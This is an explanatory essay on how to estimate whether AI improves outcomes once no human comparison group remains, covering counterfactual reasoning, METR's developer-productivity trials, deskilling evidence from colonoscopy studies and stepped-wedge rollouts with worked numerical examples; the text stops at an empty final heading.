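# How to judge whether AI improves outcomes once no human comparison group is left

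## What can no longer be known once AI handles every case?

Researchers normally test whether AI improves results by comparing two groups of cases over the same months. AI handles one group, and people working without AI handle the other, the human comparison arm. In a medical study, if the two groups were alike to begin with and patients in the AI group die less often, the AI is the likely reason.

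Comparing AI outcomes with human outcomes requires some people to still do the work without AI. Once a hospital network, taxi fleet or software company hands every case to the AI, it can keep collecting data on the AI's results, perhaps in more detail than before, but it has no new human results to compare them with.

### The effect and its missing half

The effect of an AI system is the difference between outcomes with it and without it, for the same cases at the same time. For a patient u, let Y₁(u) be the outcome if the AI handles the case and Y₀(u) the outcome if it does not. The effect on that patient is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the hospital handles each case either with the AI or without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). In his example, a fourth grader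 spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and the year-end test gives a score only for the programme the child took. For a case that the AI handled, the unobserved outcome is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to that case at the same time without the AI.

One way around the problem is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. As Holland pointed out, that confidence rests on an assumption, and it weakens if the lamp has been flickering on and off all evening. The other way is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on an individual. The average effect equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, and the two averages can come from different patients, the first from those whose cases the AI handles and the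 second from those in the human comparison arm.

This only works if the two sets of patients are comparable. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trial design, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the major purpose of a control group is to separate the effects of the treatment from the effects of other factors. A contemporaneous control group comes from the same population and covers the same period, so a bad flu season, a staff shortage or a new drug affects both groups. Random assignment addresses most other problems with comparability, since it leaves only chance differences between the patients. The guidance allows earlier patients to serve as the control when the course of an illness is predictable enough, but it treats such illnesses as unusual. Death rates across a whole hospital network are surely not that predictable.

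### One set of records, two possible worlds

Suppose a hospital network admits 100,000 patients a year. In the last year before the AI, 10,000 of them (10.0%) died. The network then switches every hospital to the AI on the same day, and 9,000 patients (9.0%) die over the following year. These figures don't show that the AI saved 1,000 lives, because no hospital went without it that year to serve as a comparison.

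The AI may have saved 1,000 lives. It did if the death rate would have stayed at 10.0% without it, because the actual rate of 9.0% would then be a reduction of one percentage point.

But suppose that a new drug came on the market in the month of the switch, and that clinicians working without the AI would have used it well enough to bring the rate down to 8.5%. The AI's effect is then 9.0 − 8.5, an increase of half a point, or 500 more deaths. The AI might simply have recommended the new drug too seldom, because its training records came from before the drug existed. The network got two thirds of the improvement it could have had and credited the AI with all of it.

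The mortality records are identical in both worlds, with 10,000 deaths and then 9,000. With a hundred times as many patients, the network could measure the 9.0% to several decimal places and still not know whether to compare it with 10.0% or 8.5%. The pharmacy's records would reveal the new drug, which would be a good reason for suspicion. But the network could not get the 8.5% from them, because that figure depends on how clinicians without the AI would have used the drug, and the network has no such clinicians left. If it had kept even a modest random group of patients on the old system, it could have estimated the missing number from that group.

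A before-and-after comparison can mislead even without a new drug. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a hypothetical organisation whose outcomes were already improving before it deployed an AI. A plain before-and-after comparison shows a gain, but extending the earlier trend past the launch date shows that the organisation did worse than it would have done without the AI. A change that would have occurred without the AI is called a secular trend, and allowing for it can shrink or reverse the apparent effect. If the network's death rate had gone from 11.2% to 10.6% to 10.0% in the years before the switch, the same slope would have given 9.4% the next year, and the AI's apparent benefit would fall from 1.0 point to 0.4. Extending the trend is much better than ignoring it, but it still misses anything that arrives at the same time as the AI,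 such as the drug.

### Three questions that need different comparators

People who ask whether an AI "works" may be asking whether it still performs as it did, whether it beats its predecessor, or whether it beats human practice. The word "uplift" adds to the confusion because AI organisations use it loosely, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to an AI, whereas OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next.

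Even when AI handles every case, its current performance can still be compared with its performance at launch, because the launch record stays on file. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) frames this comparison as a statistical test of whether performance has fallen by more than the largest drop the users chose to accept. If an AI caught 92% of sepsis cases at launch and catches 88% today, the drop of 4 points exceeds a threshold of 3, and the hospital should act, provided the samples are large enough to rule out chance. The obstacles are practical. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they note that the true diagnoses needed for checking are often late, expensive or never available.

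To learn whether the AI is better than its predecessor, evaluators need to run both versions on the same cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends a head-to-head comparison on a sealed set of cases not used in development, with assessors who do not know which system produced which answer. This comparison is still possible once AI handles every case, as long as someone keeps the old version working, although a long chain of such tests has its own weakness.

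Most people want to know whether the AI beats human practice, which requires a comparison with people doing the same work now without the AI. The standard test is a trial that randomly assigns clinicians or whole hospitals to work with or without the AI. Results have been mixed. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, list the PROTEUS trial of AI-assisted heart scans among recent failures and the INSPIRE trials of AI-guided antibiotic choice among the more positive results. Once everyone uses the AI, this comparison is no longer possible, though the other two still are.

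"Human practice" also needs a precise definition. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists who run trials of this kind. One remarked that programmers already had autocomplete before they had the AI assistant Copilot, so any measured gain is relative to some earlier tool. In the hospital example, the right comparison is with clinicians using today's drugs and ordinary software, rather than with clinicians as they worked in the year before the switch, who are easier to outperform.

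The three answers can differ. In the scenario with the new drug, the death rate among the AI's patients is 9.0% in both its first and second years, so it still performs as it did. A new version running alongside the old one has a death rate of 8.8%, so it beats its predecessor. The rate for clinicians without the AI would have been 8.5%, lower than either version's, but a manager could see only the two good results.

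Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. If a network is only choosing between two versions of the system, the older version is the right comparator. But even networks that don't intend to go back to working without AI have to decide whether the system is worth its price, whether to bring it into another specialty and how many clinicians to keep training, and those decisions depend on what people could have done without it.

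### Grading decisions and measuring outcomes

Experts could mark each of the AI's decisions right or wrong without a comparison group. This has worked well for some tasks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that its developers trained on 128,175 graded photographs and checked against the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists. Each image had one agreed answer against which the system's output could be marked.

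Grading a decision, though, is different from measuring its outcome. A grader judges whether the choice looks right given current knowledge, but a good grade does not guarantee that the patient does well afterwards. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) explain in *Position* that the colonoscopy AI that finds the most polyps is not necessarily best for patients, because some polyps grow too slowly ever to do harm and removing them carries risks. Chen and Oberst built a simulation in which patients had worse outcomes with a more accurate model. A risk calculator could even predict every death correctly without preventing any. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* makes the same point about standard accuracy scores and argues that the key question is whether AI-guided care beats usual care.

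Expert grading is a useful filter while the AI is weaker than the experts, because they can spot its blunders. Once the AI is better than they are, marking it against their answers penalises further improvement. For example, if an expert is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and all the expert's answers are used as the marking key, an AI that makes no mistakes scores 90%, while one that copies the expert, mistakes included, scores 100%.

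Panels of experts reduce this problem but don't remove it, and real gradings often rely on less than a panel. Kaul and Khurshid re-examined part of HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which GPT-4.1 grades AI answers to health questions. On 5,105 judgements about whether an answer was free of factual errors, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians all agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. Even if every unanimous verdict was right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere between 66.2% and 100%, depending on how many of the remaining cases it got right. Narrowing that range requires information from outside the graders' opinions, which medical AI research rarely uses. Of 789 evaluations of language models that nominally concerned treatment, 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the truth.

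Experts also miss errors and disagree with one another when they grade AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Intensive care is a very different setting, but there is little reason to expect errors to be easier to find when an AI outperforms its graders. Abou Mrad and colleagues report an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI raised warnings and three academic urologists judged which ones mattered. The urologists agreed only weakly, even though they read the same transcripts and used the same guidelines. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, which is a reason not to show graders the AI's answer first.

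High ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated answers from all four versions of an AI system above those from fellow physicians. The AI may have given better advice to people leaving hospital, or its advice may just have read better. Determining which would require data on the patients' later health.

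Some decisions remain easy to check however capable the AI becomes. A pharmacist can verify the arithmetic of a dose even if they can't match the AI's diagnosis. Where checking takes judgement, however, evaluators have to rely more on outcomes. A single outcome proves very little, because patients can die after excellent decisions and recover after poor ones. Only averages over many cases are informative, and those averages have to be compared with something. Expert grading therefore becomes a weaker substitute for the human comparison arm just when an organisation is most likely to have dropped that arm.

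### The main designs

Researchers have several ways to preserve the missing comparison or find a substitute for it. In a stepped-wedge rollout, sites switch to the AI one after another in random order, and the sites still waiting serve as controls over the same period. Callaway and Tsyawo (2023) note in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* that once the last site has switched, comparison-group methods can no longer recover the effect. A randomised holdout keeps a small, randomly chosen share of cases without the AI after all the others have it. A historical control uses human results from before the switch, adjusted for whatever has changed since. A frozen reference version is an old version of the AI that keeps running on a random share of cases, giving later versions a fixed point of comparison, though not a human one. When the result that matters takes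 years to appear, evaluators can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later one.

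## How does the human comparison group deteriorate before it disappears?

A human comparison group can stop being useful while it still has people in it. Some people refuse to work without the AI. Others agree but withhold the tasks where they would miss it most, or quietly use it anyway. Those who do work without the AI may have become worse at working unaided. An organisation can therefore keep publishing comparisons that no longer measure what it thinks they measure.

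The best-documented case is in software, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran nearly the same experiment twice.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

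METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they came to distrust its results. The study covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories and had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones. As before, developers described each task in advance, learned whether they could use AI for it, and recorded how long it took. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when allowed to use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

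Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, though both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

A growing share of developers said they didn't want to take part in METR's study because they would have to do half of the work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers also never finished tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs.

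The timings had also become less reliable. Developers who used AI agents often started an agent on one task and did something unrelated while they waited, then had to guess how many hours the first task had taken.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the developer holds back half of the 40, the average over the remaining 80 tasks falls to about 16%, and if the developer holds back all 40, it falls to 5%.

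The randomisation works in all three cases. Each estimate is correct for the tasks that the developer submitted, and recruiting ten times as many developers who behaved this way would only make the 5% more precise. People who refuse to join the study have the same effect on the estimate if they are the ones who would gain most.

This argument assumes that developers hold back the tasks AI would help with most. If they couldn't tell which tasks those were, the withheld tasks would be much like the submitted ones, and the average wouldn't change. There is some reason to doubt their guesses, because people in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later METR survey report (2026). But people can be far too optimistic overall and still know which tasks suit AI better than others.

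The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is the pattern we would expect if METR's argument is right, but the evidence is weak because TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap. TFD also tried a rough correction, assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, and got a speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, and nobody has data on the missing tasks to check them.

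Unfinished tasks are worse than withheld ones in one respect, because they bias the comparison even among the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose a developer is randomly assigned to do ten tasks without AI. Nine would take 5 hours each and the tenth 25 hours, an average of 7. Ten similar tasks with AI average 5 hours, so AI saves 29%. If the developer gives up on the 25-hour task and the analysis covers only finished work, the no-AI average drops to 5 hours and AI appears to save no time.

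METR also cut the pay, from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second. Each developer presumably has a minimum rate for doing half their work without AI. Someone whose minimum is $100 would join the first trial and turn down the second, even if AI had not improved in between. Since the developers with the highest minimums are probably those who benefit most from AI, the cut likely pushed the estimate further down. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the tools improved over the same months. Based on interviews and surveys, METR judges that developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed.

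METR concludes that its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true effect. The bias has limits, since the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. "Lower bound" also describes the time saved better than the value gained. Some developers told METR that they now chose more of the work agents are good at, and some said that the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they had AI. A programmer who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten appears to have saved nine hours, but may not have built it at all without AI.

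METR's developers refused openly, but people in a control group may also use AI secretly, against the rules. This is called contamination, and it was a recurring worry in Paskov and colleagues' interviews with 16 trial specialists. One specialist expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 70 with it, and a third of the control group secretly uses AI, the control average is 90 minutes and the measured saving is 20 minutes instead of 30. The specialists' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can drop their data. These remedies get harder to apply as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

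### What METR tried instead

Three of the six ways forward that METR listed keep a group without AI. Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would make it easier for people to comply. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop them from choosing what to submit. Randomising whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would also reduce the selection of tasks. But people who balk at doing half their work without AI are unlikely to agree to do all of it that way, and METR expects this design to make refusals worse. It also has less statistical power, because it compares a few dozen people instead of several hundred tasks.

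The other three, which don't use such a group, are records of how developers use AI in practice, questionnaires, and tests of what AI agents can complete by themselves. METR has tried at least three of the six, one of them shortly before it published the list.

The questionnaire went to technical workers between February and April 2026, and 349 responses passed the quality checks. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times as much value. METR's first trial covered that month and found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, although it studied different people. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about that trial. Seven people gave at least two answers of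 tenfold or more. The researchers could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

Estimates from usage records ranged even more widely. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent in January 2026 to estimate that the agent cut the time on assisted tasks by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The same selection of tasks that lowered METR's trial estimate raises this one, because people give an agent the tasks it is good at.

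METR piloted the fixed task in November 2026. In the pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4). This design solves the problem of task selection, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. But the comparison group, which worked without AI in the first two trials, now uses an older AI. The speed-up therefore compares only the two models, and can't be used to work out how either one compares with a programmer working alone.

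A whole company has no comparison group, not even one using older AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at one leading developer. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team compared Anthropic with its own past and estimated that it was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

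The no-AI trial may also become too expensive to revive. METR notes in its survey report that the extra effort of doing a task without AI grows as AI improves, and somebody has to pay for that effort. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to 2 hours, each observation without AI takes ten times as many paid hours as one with AI.

### Do people lose the skill?

Suppose an organisation pays enough, and people agree to work without AI and keep their word. The comparison can still go wrong if they have got worse at the job since the AI arrived. This loss of unaided ability is called deskilling, and the evidence that people cite most often comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software watches the same video and marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate,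 the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. (It is a surrogate for the cancers prevented.)

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, 19 experienced endoscopists did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived and 648 without its help in the three months after. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found adenomas in about 145 of the 648 later patients. At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184.

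Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once the software was in place, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. This means the endoscopists weren't saving the easy patients for the days without AI. But patients weren't randomly assigned between the two periods, so a busier clinic or younger patients in the second period would also lower the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69), but they could not adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Sánchez is similarly cautious and treats before-and-after studies like this one as signals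 that suggest a hypothesis to test.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 gave a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Every endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory report.

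Six of the endoscopists were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced ones went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and then to 36.3% without it. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly reflects who did the procedures, rather than lasting improvement. Three of the seven, all with fairly low detection rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the final phase. In a model that allows for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first is 1.03, which is practically no change. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

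Finding no significant change does not show that nothing changed. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of four percentage points would fit the trial's data. A loss confined to polyps under 5 millimetres would not show up in the results. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, and their procedures in the last phase came on average 17 months later than those in the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from the AI.

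The two studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish endoscopists did their unaided procedures during the same months they were using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians did theirs after the researchers had taken the AI away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss is temporary and fades once people work alone again. This is plausible, but neither study tested it. To test it, researchers would need to track detection rates week by week after removing the AI, because an average over a hundred procedures could easily hide low rates in the first two weeks.

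The Polish situation is more relevant to someone planning a comparison, because a clinician who works without AI on a few patients and with it on all the others is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. The Norwegian result is more useful for predicting what would happen some months after a hospital switched the AI off for good. Neither is much evidence about people who have relied on AI for ten years, or about those who trained with it from the start and never developed the unaided skill. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, offers a hint about that last group. They gave consultants ChatGPT and training for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants beat a control group on the tasks but were no better afterwards at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

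Neither colonoscopy study included endoscopists who worked without AI throughout. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people doing much simpler work, some of whom never had AI. In the first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then lost it without warning. On the next three problems, they got 57% right, compared with 73% for people who had never had the AI, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. A second experiment with better controls found a smaller gap, 71% compared with 77%.

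That is good evidence that AI caused the drop, but ten minutes of fractions can't erode a skill that took years to build. The participants may have lost patience instead, as the higher skip rate suggests. One of METR's developers similarly compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Lost patience and lost skill both worsen the human group's results, so the distinction hardly matters to an evaluator at first. It matters more when deciding what to do next, because patience probably comes back sooner.

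### Past ability or present ability

Refusal and cheating tend to make the AI look less useful than it is, whereas deskilling makes it look more useful because the comparison group performs worse. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Both may have affected the results for the returning developers in METR's second trial. Some of the change from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster could have come from developers getting slower without AI, but we can't tell how much from the ratio of their times with and without it.

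The effect of deskilling is easy to write down. Let A be the result with AI, P the result that people would achieve today if they had kept practising, and N the result that they actually achieve today without AI. Then

A − N = (A − P) + (P − N).

A comparison with today's unaided workers measures the left side. The first term on the right is the AI's advantage over the people it replaced, and the second is the skill those people have lost.

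If the whole fall in the Polish detection rate was due to deskilling and nothing else changed, P is 28.4% and N is 22.4%. If colonoscopies with AI find adenomas in 27% of patients, the AI is 4.6 points better than today's unaided endoscopists but 1.4 points worse than endoscopists who had kept their skill. Adopting the AI would then have lowered the clinic's detection rate, but switching it off tomorrow would lower it further.

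Both numbers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A hospital preparing for a week-long outage needs the 4.6, because its endoscopists will be working with the skill they have now. A hospital that hasn't yet bought the system needs the −1.4, because its endoscopists still have their skill. One considering giving up the AI permanently needs a number in between, which depends on how quickly the skill comes back and what retraining costs. If the Norwegian pattern holds, the 4.6 overstates the long-run loss. The usual mistake is to compare the AI with endoscopists who have lost skill and report the result as if they still had it.

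Deskilling can also make an AI appear to improve when it hasn't. If the AI's detection rate stays at 27% while the unaided human rate falls from 28.4% to 26.4%, 24.4% and then 22.4%, the AI's advantage in yearly comparisons will rise from −1.4 points to 0.6, 2.6 and 4.6.

The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed were concerned with a wider version of this problem. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, the comparison group inside a study, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A study can have a good control while the baseline drifts. One specialist noted that even the same group of people, tested again six months later, will perform differently because they are more used to working with AI. The same specialist called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices how far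 things have shifted in absolute terms. A reader would miss such a shift by taking METR's 1.8 as the speed-up over people without AI, when it is the speed-up over people with Opus 4.6.

The specialists recommended that researchers state their baseline explicitly. To measure deskilling, evaluators also need a record of how well people performed unaided before the AI arrived. The Polish and Norwegian researchers both had such a record from the months before the software was switched on. A hospital that starts measuring only after the rollout can still estimate N, but it has no data of its own for estimating P.

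## What can a staggered rollout show before the last site switches?

Few organisations can switch every site to an AI on the same day, because staff need training and engineers have to connect the software to each hospital's records. Meanwhile, some sites have the AI and others don't, so a human comparison group exists for a few months even if nobody planned one.

A stepped-wedge rollout makes better use of those months by randomizing the order in which sites switch. Every site starts without the AI. On dates fixed in advance, the next site or group of sites switches to it, and no site switches back. Researchers collect the same records at every site throughout. If managers chose the order themselves, they might begin with their best-run hospitals, which would have had better results even without the AI.

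Organisations like staggered rollouts because everyone gets the AI in the end. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, give this as one reason for using the design to test AI note-taking at the University of Wisconsin's health system. Their other reason was that the health system couldn't give the tool to all the clinicians at once.

### Four hospital groups over five periods

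Suppose a network divides its hospitals into four equal groups, and one group switches at the start of each period from the second onwards. Without the AI, the death rate would fall from 10% in period 1 to 9.5%, 9%, 8.5% and finally 8%, because care is improving for other reasons. The AI lowers the rate by 1 point wherever it is in use. The network would record these death rates (in per cent, with bold for groups that have the AI):

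| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | **8.5** | **8.0** | **7.5** | **7.0** |
| B | 10.0 | 9.5 | **8.0** | **7.5** | **7.0** |
| C | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | **7.5** | **7.0** |
| D | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | **7.0** |

The death rate averages 9.5% in the ten cells without the AI and 7.5% in the ten cells with it. An analyst who pools the cells will report that the AI lowers the death rate by 2 points, which is twice the true effect. The estimate is too large because the cells with the AI come from period 4 on average and the others from period 2, and the death rate would have fallen by 1 point over those two periods even without the AI.

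Comparing groups within the same period removes this error. The rates are 8.5 against 9.5 in period 2, 8 against 9 in period 3, and 7.5 against 8.5 in period 4, a difference of 1 point each time. This comparison isn't possible in period 1, when no group has the AI, or in period 5, when every group has it.

A trial in Houston shows why pooled figures need care. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports on software that looks for blocked arteries in stroke patients' scans and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four hospitals switched it on one after another during 2021. Pooled across all periods, 44 of the 140 patients treated before the switch (31%) died, compared with 13 of the 103 treated afterwards (13%). Doctors started removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software, but it's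 hard to believe that this prevented more than half of the deaths, especially as the share of patients who regained their independence did not clearly change.

The evidence on speed, the trial's main outcome, is better. The estimated saving was 11.2 minutes in a model that ignored calendar time and 11.3 minutes in one that allowed for it. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues worried about calendar time because stroke centres are always trying to treat patients faster, with or without AI. A region that switches everywhere at once can't separate the AI's effect from those other efforts so easily. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports faster treatment after a simultaneous switch, but crediting the AI depends on nothing else having changed across the region.

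### The standard model

Hospitals also differ from one another, which a comparison within periods ignores. Suppose group A treats sicker patients, so its death rate is always 2 points higher than in the table. In period 2 it would record 10.5% with the AI while the other groups recorded 9.5% without it, and the AI would look harmful. Comparing changes, a method economists call difference-in-differences, solves the problem. Group A's rate fell by 1.5 points, from 12% to 10.5%, while the rate in the other groups fell by 0.5 points. The AI's effect is the difference between the two falls, which is 1 point.

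The usual model makes such comparisons across all sites and periods together. In the notation of Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, it is

Yᵢₜ = ηᵢ + θₜ + αDᵢₜ + vᵢₜ.

Yᵢₜ is the outcome at site i in period t, here the death rate. The site effect ηᵢ covers everything that makes site i persistently better or worse than the others. The period effect θₜ is the change that all sites share in period t, such as from a bad flu season or a new drug. Dᵢₜ is 1 if site i has the AI in period t and 0 otherwise, α is the effect of the AI, and vᵢₜ is the remaining variation. In the table, η is 10 for every group, θ falls from 0 to −2 in steps of half a point, and α is −1. Group C in period 4 therefore has a death rate of 10 − 1.5 − 1 = 7.5.

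The Wisconsin trial shows how much the site effect can matter. The AI listened to consultations and drafted the clinical notes, and each "site" was a single clinician. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to get access in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial. The 23 who waited longest happened to be the most burnt out at the start. They scored 2.74 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.35 for everyone else, according to Afshar and Baumann's slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). From week 7 to week 12 they were the only ones without the AI, so a simple comparison in those weeks would have attributed to the AI a gap of about 0.4 points that existed before the trial started.

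The trial's estimates come from a model that gives each clinician a separate starting level and each period its own effect. Burnout fell by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which the researchers did not count as significant. Clinicians also spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant when Afshar and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3% of observations. Everyone knew who had the AI, so some of the improvement in burnout could be clinicians' relief at finally getting a tool they wanted.

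In another trial, pooling data across clinic groups and periods made the effect look much larger. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, studied a system that predicted which cancer patients were likely to die within six months and prompted their oncologists to talk to them about their wishes. Nine clinics started using it in groups, at four-week intervals. Among high-risk patients, the share of visits with such a conversation rose from 3.4% before the switch to 13.5% after it. Those raw figures give an odds ratio of about 4.5, but adjusting for clinic group and period reduced it to 2.62 (interval 1.84 to 3.72).

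The trial also measured treatment near the end of life. The share of patients who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Here the adjustment made the estimated effect larger, moving the odds ratio from about 0.7 to 0.25 (interval 0.11 to 0.57). A reduction is likely, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size, because only 24 patients in the comparison group had received the drugs. Manz and colleagues found no clear change in hospital deaths or in the use of intensive care or hospices.

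All these adjustments assume that, without the AI, outcomes at the different sites would have moved up and down together, which economists call parallel trends. Randomizing the order in which sites switch helps make this assumption believable, but it helps little when there are very few sites. Four hospitals can switch in only 24 orders, and chance can easily put the fastest-improving hospital first. In Houston the order was not fully random, because the academic hospital went last to give it more time to prepare.

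Waiting sites also have to carry on as usual. The Houston vendor's staff spent two days teaching each hospital about the software two or three weeks before the switch. If such training makes doctors quicker before the AI is in use, the estimated effect of the switch will be too small.

### After the last group switches

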